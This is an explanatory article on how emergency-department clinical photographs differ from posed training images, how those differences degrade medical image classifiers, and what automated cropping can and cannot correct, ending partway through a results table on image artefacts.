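# Clinical photographs taken in non-standard conditions: how they degrade medical image classifiers and what automated cropping can fix

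## How photograph classifiers work and how emergency photographs differ

A medical image classifier takes an image of a patient and returns a probability for each of several diagnoses or categories. Some classifiers process X-rays or scans, while others process colour photographs of skin, eyes, faces or wounds, many of them taken with phones. Developers have mostly built photograph classifiers using images in which the patient holds a fixed pose, at a set distance and in good light. Emergency photographs often look quite different, and a classifier can be less accurate on them. One proposed fix is automated cropping, in which software finds the relevant part of the picture, cuts it out and resizes it before the classifier runs.

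A hypothetical classifier checks photographs of the face for a drooping upper eyelid, a possible sign of a nerve palsy. Its developers photographed seated patients in an eye clinic, looking straight at the lens from about a metre away, under even light. In an emergency department, a doctor photographs a patient lying on a trolley. The patient's head has rolled towards one shoulder and turned to the side, and an oxygen mask hides the nose and cheeks. The ceiling lights are bluish, while a warm lamp shines from the left. The doctor stands so far back that the pillow and trolley rail fill most of the picture. The eyelid may droop much as it would have in the clinic, but the pixel values the classifier receives are very different.

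### From photograph to prediction

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue. A phone photograph commonly has 12 million pixels or more. Most classifiers accept only a small input of fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels (about 50,000), so software first shrinks the picture, and squeezes, trims or pads it to make it square. This removes much of the detail. If an eye spans 200 pixels of a picture 4,000 pixels wide, it is about 11 pixels wide after shrinking.

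*Mobile Imaging Solutions for Medical Diagnosis* (Zulfiker, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a general workflow for phone-based diagnosis in which the photograph is preprocessed before it reaches the model. Preprocessing can include selecting the region of interest, the part of the image that carries the diagnostic information, such as a lesion or the eyes. Automated cropping is part of this step. A system without it passes the full photograph to the model.

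The model itself has two parts, an encoder and a classification head. In *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2022) write the classifier as h = g ∘ f, where f is the encoder and g is the classification head. The encoder turns the pixel grid into a list of numbers called features, each of which responds to a visual pattern such as an edge, a texture, a patch of colour, or a combination of these. The encoder learns these patterns during training. Developers usually start with an encoder already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, then continue training it on medical images with known diagnoses.

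For each labelled image, the training software computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, equal to −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The penalty is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. The software then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty. The model can therefore learn any pattern that lowers the penalty on the training images, even if the pattern has nothing to do with the disease.

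The head converts the features into a probability for each category. The output counts as positive if the probability is above a chosen decision threshold. A common default is 0.5, though a screening tool might use 0.2 to miss fewer cases. Developers normally choose the threshold using images like those they trained on. If a photograph of an eyelid scores 0.55 when taken in the clinic and 0.45 when taken with the same patient on a trolley, a threshold of 0.5 classifies the first as positive and the second as negative.

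### What varies when the photograph is taken

Radiographs and retinal scans vary less in this way because an X-ray department controls the patient's position and the machine's settings, and a retinal camera has its own light and a chin rest. Han, Cho and colleagues (2025) write in *Planet-wide performance of a skin disease AI algorithm validated in Korea* that radiology and eye images come from specialised equipment, or from medical staff who follow DICOM, the common technical standard for medical images. Most skin images outside research, they write, come from consumer cameras and phones, without a standard procedure and often from people with no medical training. The same is true of phone photographs of faces and wounds.

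The table gives the main things that can change between one photograph and the next.

| What varies | Example in an emergency photograph |
|---|---|
| Distance | The photographer stands at the foot of the trolley and the face is small in the picture |
| Framing | The rash lies at the edge of the picture, with part of it outside |
| In-plane tilt | The head rests on one shoulder, so the line between the eyes slopes |
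| Out-of-plane turn | The patient faces the wall and the nose hides part of the far eye |
| Posture | The patient lies flat, and the soft tissue of the cheeks and neck settles backwards |
| Covering | A mask, dressing, tube or hand lies over the skin |
| Focus | The camera focuses on the bed rail, or the patient shivers |
| Light | A lamp on one side leaves half the face in shadow |
| Colour | A warm bulb gives pale skin a yellow cast |
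| Phone processing | Software smooths away speckle and a faint rash with it |

Hospitals publish instructions to prevent some of these faults. St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne's *Photographing dermatological conditions* asks patients to hold the phone parallel to the skin and at least 30 to 45 cm away. People follow such advice unevenly. *Feasibility study of mobile phone photography as a possible outcome measure* assessed photographs that patients with systemic sclerosis, a disease that can cause sores on the fingers, took of their own lesions. About 77% of the photographs were sufficiently in focus and 77% had the lesion in the centre, but only 17% had even lighting and 81% contained some shadow. Trained clinicians also take poor photographs, though generally less often. According to the review *Store-and-Forward Images in Teledermatology*, several studies rated roughly 5% to 20% of trained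 clinicians' images as low or poor quality, against about 10% to 40% of patients'.

Emergency department staff also work in haste, and some patients cannot pose. *eConsultation in Plastic and Reconstructive Surgery* describes standardised photography as less practical in the emergency room when staff are triaging surgical patients. *Experience, knowledge, practices and attitudes of emergency department medical staff regarding teledermatology* (Walter, Chiew and Martin, 2025) surveyed 79 staff at one Sydney hospital and found that photographic technique varied and 54.4% were concerned about the quality of their own pictures.

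Those worries may be overstated, at least for human readers. Smith (2025) reported in HCPLive that 94.6% of skin photographs were acceptable in another study led by Walter. But a photograph that is good enough for a dermatologist can still be a poor input for a classifier, which usually has only the pixels. A dermatologist can ignore a trolley in the background, allow for yellow lighting and telephone the ward with a question.

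### What the phone does to the picture

The problem in the last row of the table is the easiest to overlook because it occurs even when the photographer does everything right. A phone processes the sensor's readings heavily before it saves a picture. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) describes the usual steps. White balance rescales the colours so that white objects look white. Denoising smooths out random speckle. Demosaicing fills in missing colour values, since each point on a typical sensor records only one of the three colours. Colour conversion and tone mapping then adjust hue and brightness for display, and JPEG compression discards fine detail to make the file smaller. White balance could weaken the yellow of jaundice, and denoising could blur a fine rash.

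Payne, Woywodt and colleagues (2026), in *How a lack of visual fidelity in patient-generated images risks compromising care*, raised this as a safety problem for remote consultations. In an article about the work published by Bangor University, members of the team write that phones' automatic processing and compression shift colours and remove fine detail, which can flatten rashes, soften swelling and change the colour of lesions. They add that signs are more likely to be missed in people with darker skin. ICT&Health's *When smartphone images misrepresent clinical truth* (2026) describes a chain of distortions running from the camera through the video platform to the doctor's screen. A classifier reads the file directly, so it avoids the screen's distortions but is still exposed to the earlier ones.

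The Bangor article gives examples but no measurements, and ICT&Health lists the effect on specific clinical signs among the things researchers still need to quantify. *Region-Specific Calibration Achieves Excellent Inter-Device Reliability for Smartphone Dermatology* (Kang and Kim, 2025) compares the colour in images of the same 965 Korean faces from a professional camera, a tablet and a phone. It uses ΔE, a measure of visible colour difference, and treats values under 2 as clinically acceptable. The phone differed from the professional camera by 10.6 on average and the tablet by 13.3. Even the closest single pair differed by 3.45. Average redness was 17.9 on the professional camera and between 10.1 and 10.5 on the other two devices, a large loss for any classifier that depends on inflammation.

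The devices don't account for all of the colour difference, because the professional camera stood in a measurement room with its own lighting, while the phone and tablet pictures came from a waiting room with ordinary ceiling lights. The figures therefore reflect the combined effect of camera and room, which is arguably the more useful comparison for a model moved from a photographic studio to an emergency bay. A mathematical colour correction reduced the phone's average difference to 4.1, still above the limit. To fit the correction, Kang and Kim needed pictures of the same faces from both cameras, which an emergency department will rarely have.

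### Acquisition shift and case-mix shift

The general name for a mismatch between training and use is distribution shift. Write x for an image and y for its correct label. Su, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis*, define a domain as a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives how often each combination of image and label occurs. In the broad sense, distribution shift means that this distribution differs between the two settings:

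p_train(x, y) ≠ p_use(x, y)

Su and colleagues then narrow the term to covariate shift, where the mix of images changes but the probability of disease given a particular image, p(y | x), stays the same. This definition is convenient for designing algorithms but too narrow for emergency care, where p(y | x) also changes because disease is more common in some clinics than in others. A photograph of a mildly red eye should raise more concern in a clinic where 40 in 100 patients have a serious eye disease than in one where 4 in 100 do, even if the two photographs are identical.

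It helps to split the distribution by cause. Let z stand for the patient (disease, severity, age, skin colour) and c for the capture conditions, from pose and light to the phone's software. Then, summing over all patients and conditions,

p(x, y) = Σ p(z, y) · p(c | z) · p(x | z, c)

The first factor describes which patients arrive and what illnesses or injuries they have, and a change in it is called case-mix shift. The second describes how staff photograph each kind of patient, and a change in it is called acquisition shift. The third describes how physics and software turn a given patient under given conditions into pixels, and it stays the same.

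Researchers can isolate acquisition shift by photographing the same patients in different ways. Saade and colleagues, in *Teledermatology Diagnostic Accuracy*, photographed 360 patients in three ways each, and even specialists' agreement with the in-person diagnosis fell from 87% on standardised pictures to 79% on pictures patients took unassisted. Ordinary clinical data rarely include such matched photographs. *Differences between Patient and Clinician Submitted Images* compared 628 Stanford cases that had patient-taken photographs with 1,719 that had clinic-taken ones. Because two such groups can differ in patient characteristics as well as image quality, the study examined both.

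Both shifts usually occur together in emergency care. Patients arrive earlier in an illness, or sicker, or injured, and fewer of them are the routine outpatients who fill many training sets. Test sets can be unrepresentative even outside emergency care. Han and colleagues note that most skin test sets contain fewer than ten benign cases for each malignant one, which makes cancer look far more common than it is. The two shifts are also linked through the middle factor of the equation, because the sickest patients are the ones who lie down, wear masks and can't turn to face the camera.

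That tie can produce a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Researchers in Denmark trained a model on roughly 28,000 phone photographs of hospital patients to rank them by their risk of dying soon. New Atlas' *A photograph of your face could hide clues of an early death* points out that the model could be picking up posture or the way staff took the picture, along with real signs of frailty. Nobody has shown that it does, and covering the eyes reduced its performance more than covering the nose or mouth, which suggests that much of the information comes from the face itself. But if staff tended to photograph the sickest patients lying flat, lying flat would predict death on the wards. In an emergency department, where nearly everyone lies on a trolley, the same feature would raise nearly everyone's score. The mix of patients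 would differ too, since staff took fewer than one in ten of the Danish photographs on the first day in hospital.

### How to measure a classifier's performance

An example with ten invented patients, four of whom have the disease, illustrates the usual measures. The classifier scores a posed photograph of each patient, then a second photograph taken with the patient on a trolley. In this example, every trolley photograph scores 30% lower than the posed photograph of the same patient. The decision threshold is 0.5.

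| Patient | Disease | Posed photograph | Trolley photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| B | Yes | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| C | Yes | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| D | Yes | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| E | No | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| F | No | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| G | No | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| H | No | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| I | No | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| J | No | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the classifier marks positive. On the posed photographs it is 3 of 4, or 75%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it marks negative, here 5 of 6, or 83%. Both depend on the threshold.

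AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the diseased patient scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 0.875.

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often the disease occurs, so that about 30% of all patients who score about 0.3 have it. A rough check is to compare the average score with the share of patients who have the disease. For the posed photographs these are close, at 0.43 and 40%.

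The classifier ranks the patients in the same order on the trolley photographs, so the AUC is still 0.875. Sensitivity has dropped to 50% because patient C now falls below the threshold, and specificity has risen to 100% because patient E does too. The average score is 0.30 while 40% of patients are ill, so calibration is worse. Accuracy is 80% on both sets of photographs, so a report that gave only accuracy and AUC would show no effect of the trolley. The flip rate, which is the share of patients whose predicted class changes between two images of the same thing, does show it. Here it is 2 in 10, or 20%.

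Case-mix shift can make a classifier's positive results less reliable even when its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With the posed photographs, 3 of the 4 positive results are correct. In a group of 1,000 patients of whom 40 have the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 30 correct positive results and 160 false ones, so only 16% of the positive results would be correct.

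External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a place that supplied no training data. This is much harder and more informative than testing it on images held back from the original hospital. But the new hospital usually differs in both its patients and its photography, so if sensitivity falls there, it is unclear which difference is responsible. Photographing the same patients twice, as in the table, isolates the effect of the photography, but someone has to take the second picture.

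## What cropping can and cannot undo in principle

Some differences between a posed photograph and a trolley photograph involve only the face's position, size and tilt, and software can largely reverse these before the classifier runs. Other differences affect what information the camera recorded, and cropping does not change them.

### The cropping procedure

A typical automated cropping system works in five steps.

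1. A detector finds the region of interest. The detector is a separate model, trained on photographs in which people have drawn a box round the lesion or the eyes. It returns the coordinates of a rectangle and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detectors usually work on a shrunken copy of the photograph, so the software scales the coordinates back up and makes its cut in the original.
2. The software enlarges the box by a margin, perhaps 20% on each side.
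3. If the detector returned a rotated box, the software turns the picture by the same angle in the opposite direction. For a tilt of θ, a pixel at offset (u, v) from the centre of the box moves to (u cos θ + v sin θ, v cos θ − u sin θ).
4. The software cuts out the box and resizes it to the classifier's input size. It can stretch the crop to fit, which changes the proportions unless the crop already has the right shape. Or it can shrink the crop evenly and fill the leftover space with blank pixels (padding).
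5. The classifier processes the crop and returns its probabilities.

The margin allows for small errors in the box and keeps some of the surrounding skin. *TrueImage* (2020), which presents a program that checks the quality of patients' photographs, treats a high share of lesion pixels near the edge of the picture as a sign of too little context. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning–Based Precision Cropping of Eye Regions in Strabismus Photographs*, accept slightly oversized boxes because the boundary of the eye socket is hard to define precisely.

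Levelling can leave a face upside down even when the detector places the box perfectly, because a rectangle looks the same after half a turn. This matters in emergency care, where a doctor may take the picture from behind the patient's head. The system therefore also has to work out which way is up, for example by checking which side of the eyes the nose is on.

Developers also need to train the classifier on images cropped the same way. A classifier trained on full frames has learned from small faces surrounded by background, so a tight crop would differ from its training images as much as a badly framed photograph does.

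### Intersection over union

Developers measure a detector's accuracy by comparing its box with one drawn by a person. The usual measure is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 if the boxes match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. Suppose an expert's box is 600 pixels square and the detector's box is the same size but 100 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 500 × 600 = 300,000 pixels and the two boxes together cover 420,000, so the IoU is 0.71. With an error of 200 pixels it would be 0.50.

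Developers then choose how high the IoU must be for a box to count as correct. *Alpha-IoU* (2021) describes two common scores based on average precision, which summarizes how many regions a detector finds and how many false boxes it produces. AP50 uses an IoU cut-off of 0.5, while the stricter mAP50:95 averages the results over ten cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95. For rotated boxes the overlap can be an irregular polygon, and Wu and colleagues find its area by dividing it into triangles.

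IoU is only a rough guide to whether a crop will suit a classifier. *Intersection over Union with smoothing for bounding box regression* (2023) points out that IoU does not distinguish between different alignments of two boxes if the overlap is equal, so an error to the left scores the same as an error to the right. IoU also does not distinguish a box that is too small from one that is too big. If a lesion fills a box 300 pixels square, a box 212 pixels square inside it has an IoU of 0.50 and cuts away half of the area. A box 424 pixels square around it also has an IoU of 0.50 but keeps the whole lesion. The larger crop could be usable, while the smaller one may have removed an irregular border that would have indicated melanoma.

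### Position, size and in-plane tilt

Size in the frame is where cropping helps most obviously. Suppose a lesion is 300 pixels wide in a photograph 3,000 pixels square, and the classifier accepts 224 by 224 pixels. Without cropping, the lesion's width at the input is

300 × 224 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 22 pixels

If the software first cuts out a 600-pixel square around the lesion, the width is

300 × 224 ÷ 600 = 112 pixels

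The lesion now covers about 25 times as many input pixels and is in the centre, wherever it was in the original photograph. In a second photograph taken from twice as far away, the lesion would be 150 pixels wide, but a 300-pixel crop would again make it 112 pixels wide at the input.

Cropping improves detail only if the original photograph has enough pixels. If the lesion were 60 pixels wide, a 120-pixel crop would need to be nearly doubled in size to reach 224 pixels. The software would fill the gaps by blending neighbouring pixels, so the lesion would be the right size but blurry.

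In-plane tilt is a bigger problem for long, narrow regions than for round ones. Suppose a strip containing both eyes is 4 units wide and 1 unit high, and the patient's head tilts by 20 degrees. The smallest upright box that contains the strip has

width = 4 cos 20° + 1 sin 20° ≈ 4.10

height = 4 sin 20° + 1 cos 20° ≈ 2.31

The box therefore has an aspect ratio of about 1.8:1, compared with 4:1 for a level strip. The strip fills only 42% of the box, and the rest is forehead, nose and cheek.

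If the software stretches every crop to a square input, the two shapes distort the eyes by different amounts. In a crop of a level strip, a round iris becomes an oval four times as tall as it is wide. In the upright box around the tilted strip, the same iris is only 1.8 times as tall as wide, and the line between the eyes steepens from 20 degrees to about 33. A classifier trained on level strips would have had few examples of eyes with this shape. Wu and colleagues give this kind of distortion as a reason for correcting head tilt in photographs of people with strabismus (misaligned eyes).

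If the crop box tilts with the eyes, every crop has a 4:1 aspect ratio before resizing. Resizing then distorts every image in the same way, and the classifier can learn to work with that distortion. Padding an upright box would keep the iris round, but the eyes would still slope.

Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, used a similar procedure on ultrasound images of the heart. Their software masked the area outside the scan, cropped the image to what was left and resized it with padding. Models that outline a heart chamber then worked much better on images from some other collections, but not all. They conclude that much of the apparent difference between collections came from framing. Ultrasound images don't contain trolleys or lamps, so framing probably accounts for less of the problem in emergency photographs.

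### Turning, perspective and posture

The table sets out what cropping does to each kind of variation. Only the first three rows are largely correctable.

| Variation | Effect of cropping | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the frame | Moves the region to the centre | Stretching, if the region was near the edge of a wide-angle picture |
| Size in the frame | Gives the region a standard size | Missing detail, if the region covered few pixels |
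| In-plane tilt | A rotated box levels the region | Slight softening from moving the pixels |
| Out-of-plane turn | None | Hidden surfaces and foreshortening |
| Close-range perspective | Adjusts overall size only | Near features still too large compared with far ones |
| Covering | Removes objects outside the box | Skin hidden under a mask, tube or dressing |
| Blur | Makes it larger at the input | Lost edges and texture |
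| Light and colour | Removes coloured surroundings | Shadow and colour cast on the skin itself |
| Posture | None | Soft tissue in a different place |

When a patient turns away from the camera, a flat patch of skin looks narrower. At an angle of θ, its apparent width is its true width times cos θ, so at 60 degrees it looks half as wide. Software that knew the angle could restore the patch's proportions, but the camera would have recorded only half as many pixels across it. A face isn't flat, so turning it hides some parts completely. In *Craniofacial superimposition*, a review of how forensic scientists match skulls to photographs, Stephan, Healy and colleagues (2022) compare the visible edge of a face to a horizon, which hides whatever lies behind it and shifts whenever the camera moves.

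Perspective depends on distance in a similar way. The size of a feature on the camera's sensor is approximately

size on sensor = focal length × real size ÷ distance

If two features have the same real size, the nearer one looks larger by the ratio of their distances from the camera. A feature 30 cm away looks 40 ÷ 30 = 1.33 times as large as one 40 cm away. If the photographer steps back so that the distances are 150 and 160 cm, the ratio falls to 1.07. Resizing the picture scales both features equally, so it doesn't change the ratio. Stephan and colleagues explain that enlarging or shrinking a picture to match another corrects its overall scale, but not the relative size of the features, which surfaces are visible, or the stretching of objects near the edge. In their demonstration, a tennis ball near the edge of the picture looked wider and shorter than an identical one in the centre.

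The distortion can be large at selfie distance. Rutgers' *selfies drive self image and may lead many seek plastic surgery* describes a mathematical model in which the base of the nose looks about 30% wider at 12 inches than at 5 feet, and the tip 7% wider. In measurements on real photographs, reported by Wolters Kluwer (2022), the nose was 6.4% longer at 12 inches than in standard clinical photographs and the chin 12% shorter. The nose figures are not directly comparable because one set measures width and the other length, but both show a larger nose at close range. Eye surgeons' standards avoid most of this effect by using longer distances. *Photodocumentation in oculoplastic surgery* lists 3 metres for the full face and 1 metre for a drooping eyelid.

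This makes a distant photograph less of a problem than it seems. Stephan and colleagues photographed the same person from 3.5 metres with a wide-angle lens and with a long lens. When they cropped and enlarged the wide-angle picture, the face lined up exactly with the one in the long-lens picture, though it showed less detail. A doctor who stands well back and crops the picture therefore gets more accurate facial proportions than one who holds the phone close, provided that the sensor has enough pixels and the picture is sharp.

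Cropping cannot undo a change in posture, because the body itself has changed. Tekin, Karaca and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the Supine Position and Anesthesia on Nasal Anthropometric Measurements*, photographed 35 people awaiting nose surgery, first upright and then lying down, with the same camera at about 1.5 metres. The average angle between forehead and nose fell from 148.0 to 145.1 degrees, and the angle between nose and upper lip rose from 99.1 to 102.3. These changes are small compared with the variation between people, which had standard deviations of roughly 8 and 12 degrees. The direction of the change in the forehead angle is also uncertain, because an earlier study cited by Tekin and colleagues found the angle wider lying down, although that study compared X-rays of upright patients with CT scans of patients lying flat.

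Posture also moves the cheeks and throat. In *Structural Characteristics of Facial Sagging*, Oya, Takeuchi and colleagues (2026) took three-dimensional images of 220 women lying down and standing. Facial skin shifted further and cheek volume changed more in older women. *Cephalometric Measurements of Upper Airway at Upright and Supine Posture* examined adults with sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. One measure of airway width was 8.8 mm upright and 6.3 mm lying down, while the tongue shortened from 74.8 to 70.7 mm. Such changes could affect a photograph of the open mouth. None of these studies ran a classifier, so they show only that posture alters the anatomy a classifier would be given. For example, a drooping cheek might be less obvious when gravity pulls it towards the ear instead of the jaw, and cropping could not correct that.

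### Why software cannot recover what the camera missed

Suppose one patient has a faint rash and another has none, but both photographs are so blurred that they are identical. Any program that processes only the photographs must treat them the same way. It might leave both pictures smooth or draw a rash on both, but its output cannot show which patient has the rash.

The general result is the data processing inequality. With x for the photograph and y for the diagnosis as before, let z be the crop. The software makes z from x alone, so z can depend on y only through x. It follows that

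I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The crop can carry as much information about the diagnosis as the photograph, or less, but never more. The same holds for sharpening, colour correction and generative tools that add realistic detail. The added detail comes from the photographs used to train the tool, and it may be wrong for this patient.

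Cropping can help a classifier even though it adds no information to the image. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that no image processing can improve the accuracy of the best possible classifier, one that knows the exact probability of each class given each image. Real classifiers have to estimate those probabilities from a limited number of examples, and processing can help them.

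Their proof uses a simplified problem with two classes. Each image is a list of d numbers, scattered around an average for its class. The classifier estimates the two averages from N training examples per class, then assigns a new image to the nearer one. The processing step reduces the list to k numbers while keeping all of the difference between the classes. With equal numbers of training examples in each class, the approximate error rate before processing is

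Q( √S ÷ √[ (d/2S + 1)/N + d/(4S·N²) + 1 ] )

where S measures how far apart the classes are and Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. After processing, k replaces d. As an illustration, take S = 4 and N = 50. With 1,000 numbers per image the error rate is about 14%, and with 100 it is about 4%. The best possible classifier would be wrong 2.3% of the time in either case. The irrelevant numbers contain no misleading message, but each adds a little noise to the estimated averages.

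Background pixels in a clinical photograph can do similar harm. A classifier with only a few hundred training images may learn meaningless patterns in pillows and curtains. The comparison with the proof is limited, because Turgeman and Tirer choose a processing step that keeps the whole difference between the classes, while a crop does so only if the pixels it discards had no diagnostic value.

Cropping has two further advantages that are consistent with the inequality. First, the region of interest loses less detail when the software shrinks the picture to the input size. In the lesion example, shrinking the whole frame throws away most of the lesion's detail, while cropping first throws away background instead. Second, cropping can make an emergency photograph more like the training images. Turgeman and Tirer note that processing that makes images more like the training data should help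 an already trained classifier, and they leave this case out of their proofs because it is not surprising.

Information that the photograph lost has to come from elsewhere, such as another picture or an examination of the patient. Dermatologists often work this way already, and *Beyond Blur* (2026) observes that they assess a case from several photographs together, including regional, close-up and angled views.

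### What cropping removes or makes worse

Skin around a lesion can help with the diagnosis. *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (Rahi, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) lists the change from lesion to normal skin, local contrast, redness and surrounding pigment as useful signs. A crop with a margin keeps most of these signs, but blacking out everything except the lesion does not. *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation on the Performance of Dermatoscopic Image* (2020) found that blacking out the surrounding skin made classification worse.

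A crop that leaves a margin of a few centimetres still excludes the rest of the body, which can help with diagnosis. Shingles usually forms a band on one side of the body, but a close crop of a few blisters could just as well show another infection. A scaly patch on an elbow suggests psoriasis more strongly than the same patch on an eyelid. A patient's other moles can also help in assessing a suspicious one. *CIFF-Net* (2023), which presents a melanoma classifier that compares several lesions from one patient, describes one patient whose lesions all looked severe but were benign and resembled one another, and another whose malignant lesion looked less alarming but differed from the rest. *Photodocumentation in oculoplastic surgery* describes how surgeons who photograph tumours around the eye take a second, zoomed-out picture to show the location.

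Standardising size and tilt can also remove a sign of disease. After the cropping in the earlier example, a 3 mm mole and a 12 mm mole both fill 112 pixels, even though a width above about 6 mm is a common warning sign of melanoma. In the full frame, a nearby fingernail or ear would have given a sense of scale. Similarly, some people with a weak eye muscle tilt their heads to avoid double vision, and rotating the crop to level the eyes hides this. Developers can avoid these losses fairly easily by also giving the classifier the original tilt angle or a small copy of the full frame, although neither helps much when the head is tilted only because of a pillow.

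Cropping makes blur more visible at the classifier's input. If camera shake smears each point across 10 pixels of the 3,000-pixel photograph, the smear is less than 1 pixel wide after the full frame shrinks to 224 pixels, but nearly 4 pixels wide after a 600-pixel crop shrinks to the same size. The crop still contains more detail than the shrunken frame, but a classifier trained on sharp crops may respond to the soft edges in ways its developers never tested. Cropping can also make colour harder to correct, because it removes the white sheet or pillow that would have revealed a yellow light.

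Cropping removes only some of the shortcuts a classifier can learn. Rahi and colleagues mention rulers, skin markings and image borders as features that skin classifiers may use instead of the lesion. A crop removes a ruler at the edge of the frame, along with the trolley rail and the curtain, but it keeps a surgeon's pen mark next to the mole, a tube across the cheek and the colour cast of a particular camera. Cropping can also create a shortcut. If staff stood further away when photographing the sickest patients, those patients' crops would be blurrier, and a classifier could learn to associate blur with severe illness.

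### When the detector gets the box wrong

Every cropping system adds a second model that can fail. Let p be the share of photographs for which the detector produces a good crop, meaning one that contains the whole region of interest with a reasonable margin. Let g be the classifier's accuracy on good crops and b its accuracy on bad ones. Each photograph falls into one group or the other, so

overall accuracy = p × g + (1 − p) × b

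The following numbers are illustrative. With g = 0.90 and b = 0.55, a detector that succeeds on 95% of photographs gives

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.55 ≈ 0.88

If the detector succeeds on only 70% of emergency photographs, the result is

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.55 ≈ 0.80

The classifier hasn't changed, but the system is 8 or 9 percentage points less accurate. The formula also shows when cropping is worth doing at all. If a classifier trained on full frames has accuracy F on the same photographs, cropping comes out ahead only when

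p > (F − b) ÷ (g − b)

With F = 0.80, the detector has to succeed on more than about 71% of photographs to help. At 70%, the hospital would do very slightly better without it.

This calculation assumes that g stays at 0.90 in the emergency department, which is unlikely. The detector and the classifier tend to fail on the same photographs because both depend on visible edges, contrast and familiar shapes, and both are usually trained on clear pictures. A mask that hides the features a detector uses can also hide the signs a classifier needs. Wu and colleagues attribute low detector confidence to occlusion, motion blur or poor light, all of which would also make classification harder.

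Suppose, again for illustration, that 60% of emergency photographs are clear and 40% are difficult. Accuracy on bad crops is 0.55 for both.

| | Clear photographs | Difficult photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all photographs | 60% | 40% |
| Good crops | 98% | 60% |
| Accuracy on good crops | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.91 | 0.67 |

Across all the photographs, the detector succeeds 83% of the time and the classifier's accuracy is 0.82. A perfect detector would raise accuracy only to 0.85, because many of the photographs that the current detector misses would still be dark, blurred or partly covered when cropped correctly. A developer who knew the 83% success rate but used the classifier's accuracy on good crops from clear photographs would predict 0.86 with the current detector and 0.92 with a perfect one.

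## Experiments that alter or repeat the photograph

The most direct way to measure how photography affects a classifier is to keep the patient and the disease the same and change only the image. Researchers can blur or darken an existing picture with software, or photograph the same lesion several times. Either way, as in the earlier trolley example, case-mix shift cannot explain any change in the classifier's output.

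Such experiments can also expose errors when nobody knows the diagnosis. If a classifier that chooses between melanoma and benign mole gives different answers for two photographs of one lesion, one of the answers must be wrong. With e₁ and e₂ for the error rates on the first and second sets of photographs, and f for the flip rate,

e₁ + e₂ ≥ f

A flip rate of 20% therefore means an average error rate of at least 10% across the two sets. A classifier with a flip rate of zero can still be inaccurate, because it can make the same mistake on both photographs.

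### Graded damage to images of moles

In *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*, Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021) damaged images of skin lesions by controlled amounts and measured how quickly two classifiers got worse. The images came from a public archive of dermoscopic pictures, which clinicians take through a magnifier with its own light. These pictures are more uniform than ordinary phone photographs, but the team modelled the damage on faults it had seen in phone pictures of moles.

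The two classifiers were Inception-v3 and Wide ResNet-101-2, both standard networks at the time. Petrie and colleagues trained each on a diagnostic task, separating melanoma from everything else, and a management task, separating lesions that needed a biopsy from those a doctor could safely watch. The diagnostic training set had 4,319 images, including 1,728 of melanoma, and the management set had 17,729. The researchers repeated the random split into training and test images nine times and averaged the results.

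They then applied six artefacts to the test images, one at a time and at several strengths:

- general blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours in all directions
- motion blur, which does the same in one direction only
- a red shift, which raises the red values
- a blue shift, which lowers the red values
- a change in brightness
- a change in saturation, or how vivid the colours are

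The table gives the results on the diagnostic task. For general blur, the strength is σ, the spread of the averaging in pixels. Specificity is measured at a sensitivity of 0.84, about the sensitivity dermatologists achieved on a similar task.

| Blur (σ) | Fine contrast left | Wide ResNet AUC | Wide ResNet specificity | Inception AUC | Inception specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
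| 1.00 | 82% | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 2.17 | 39% | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 3.33 | 11% | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 4.50 | 2% | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.49 |

The second column is a calculation added here to show what blur of each strength does to fine detail. For a pattern that repeats every P pixels, such as a net of thin pigmented lines, the share of contrast that survives is

exp(−2π²σ² ÷ P²)

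The column uses P = 10. With P = 40, 78% of the contrast remains even at the strongest blur, so a lesion's rough outline would still be visible after its texture had gone.

At the strongest blur, Wide ResNet's AUC falls to 0.62, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing, and false alarms rise from 15 to 65 per 100 lesions that are not melanoma. Petrie and colleagues kept sensitivity at 0.84 by choosing a new decision threshold for each level of blur. A clinic would keep its original threshold, so some of the errors could be missed melanomas instead of false alarms.

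The other artefacts did less harm. The next table shows the strongest version of each, again on the diagnostic task.

| Change to the image | Wide ResNet AUC | Wide ResNet specificity | Inception AUC | Inception specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Motion blur (5.5) | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
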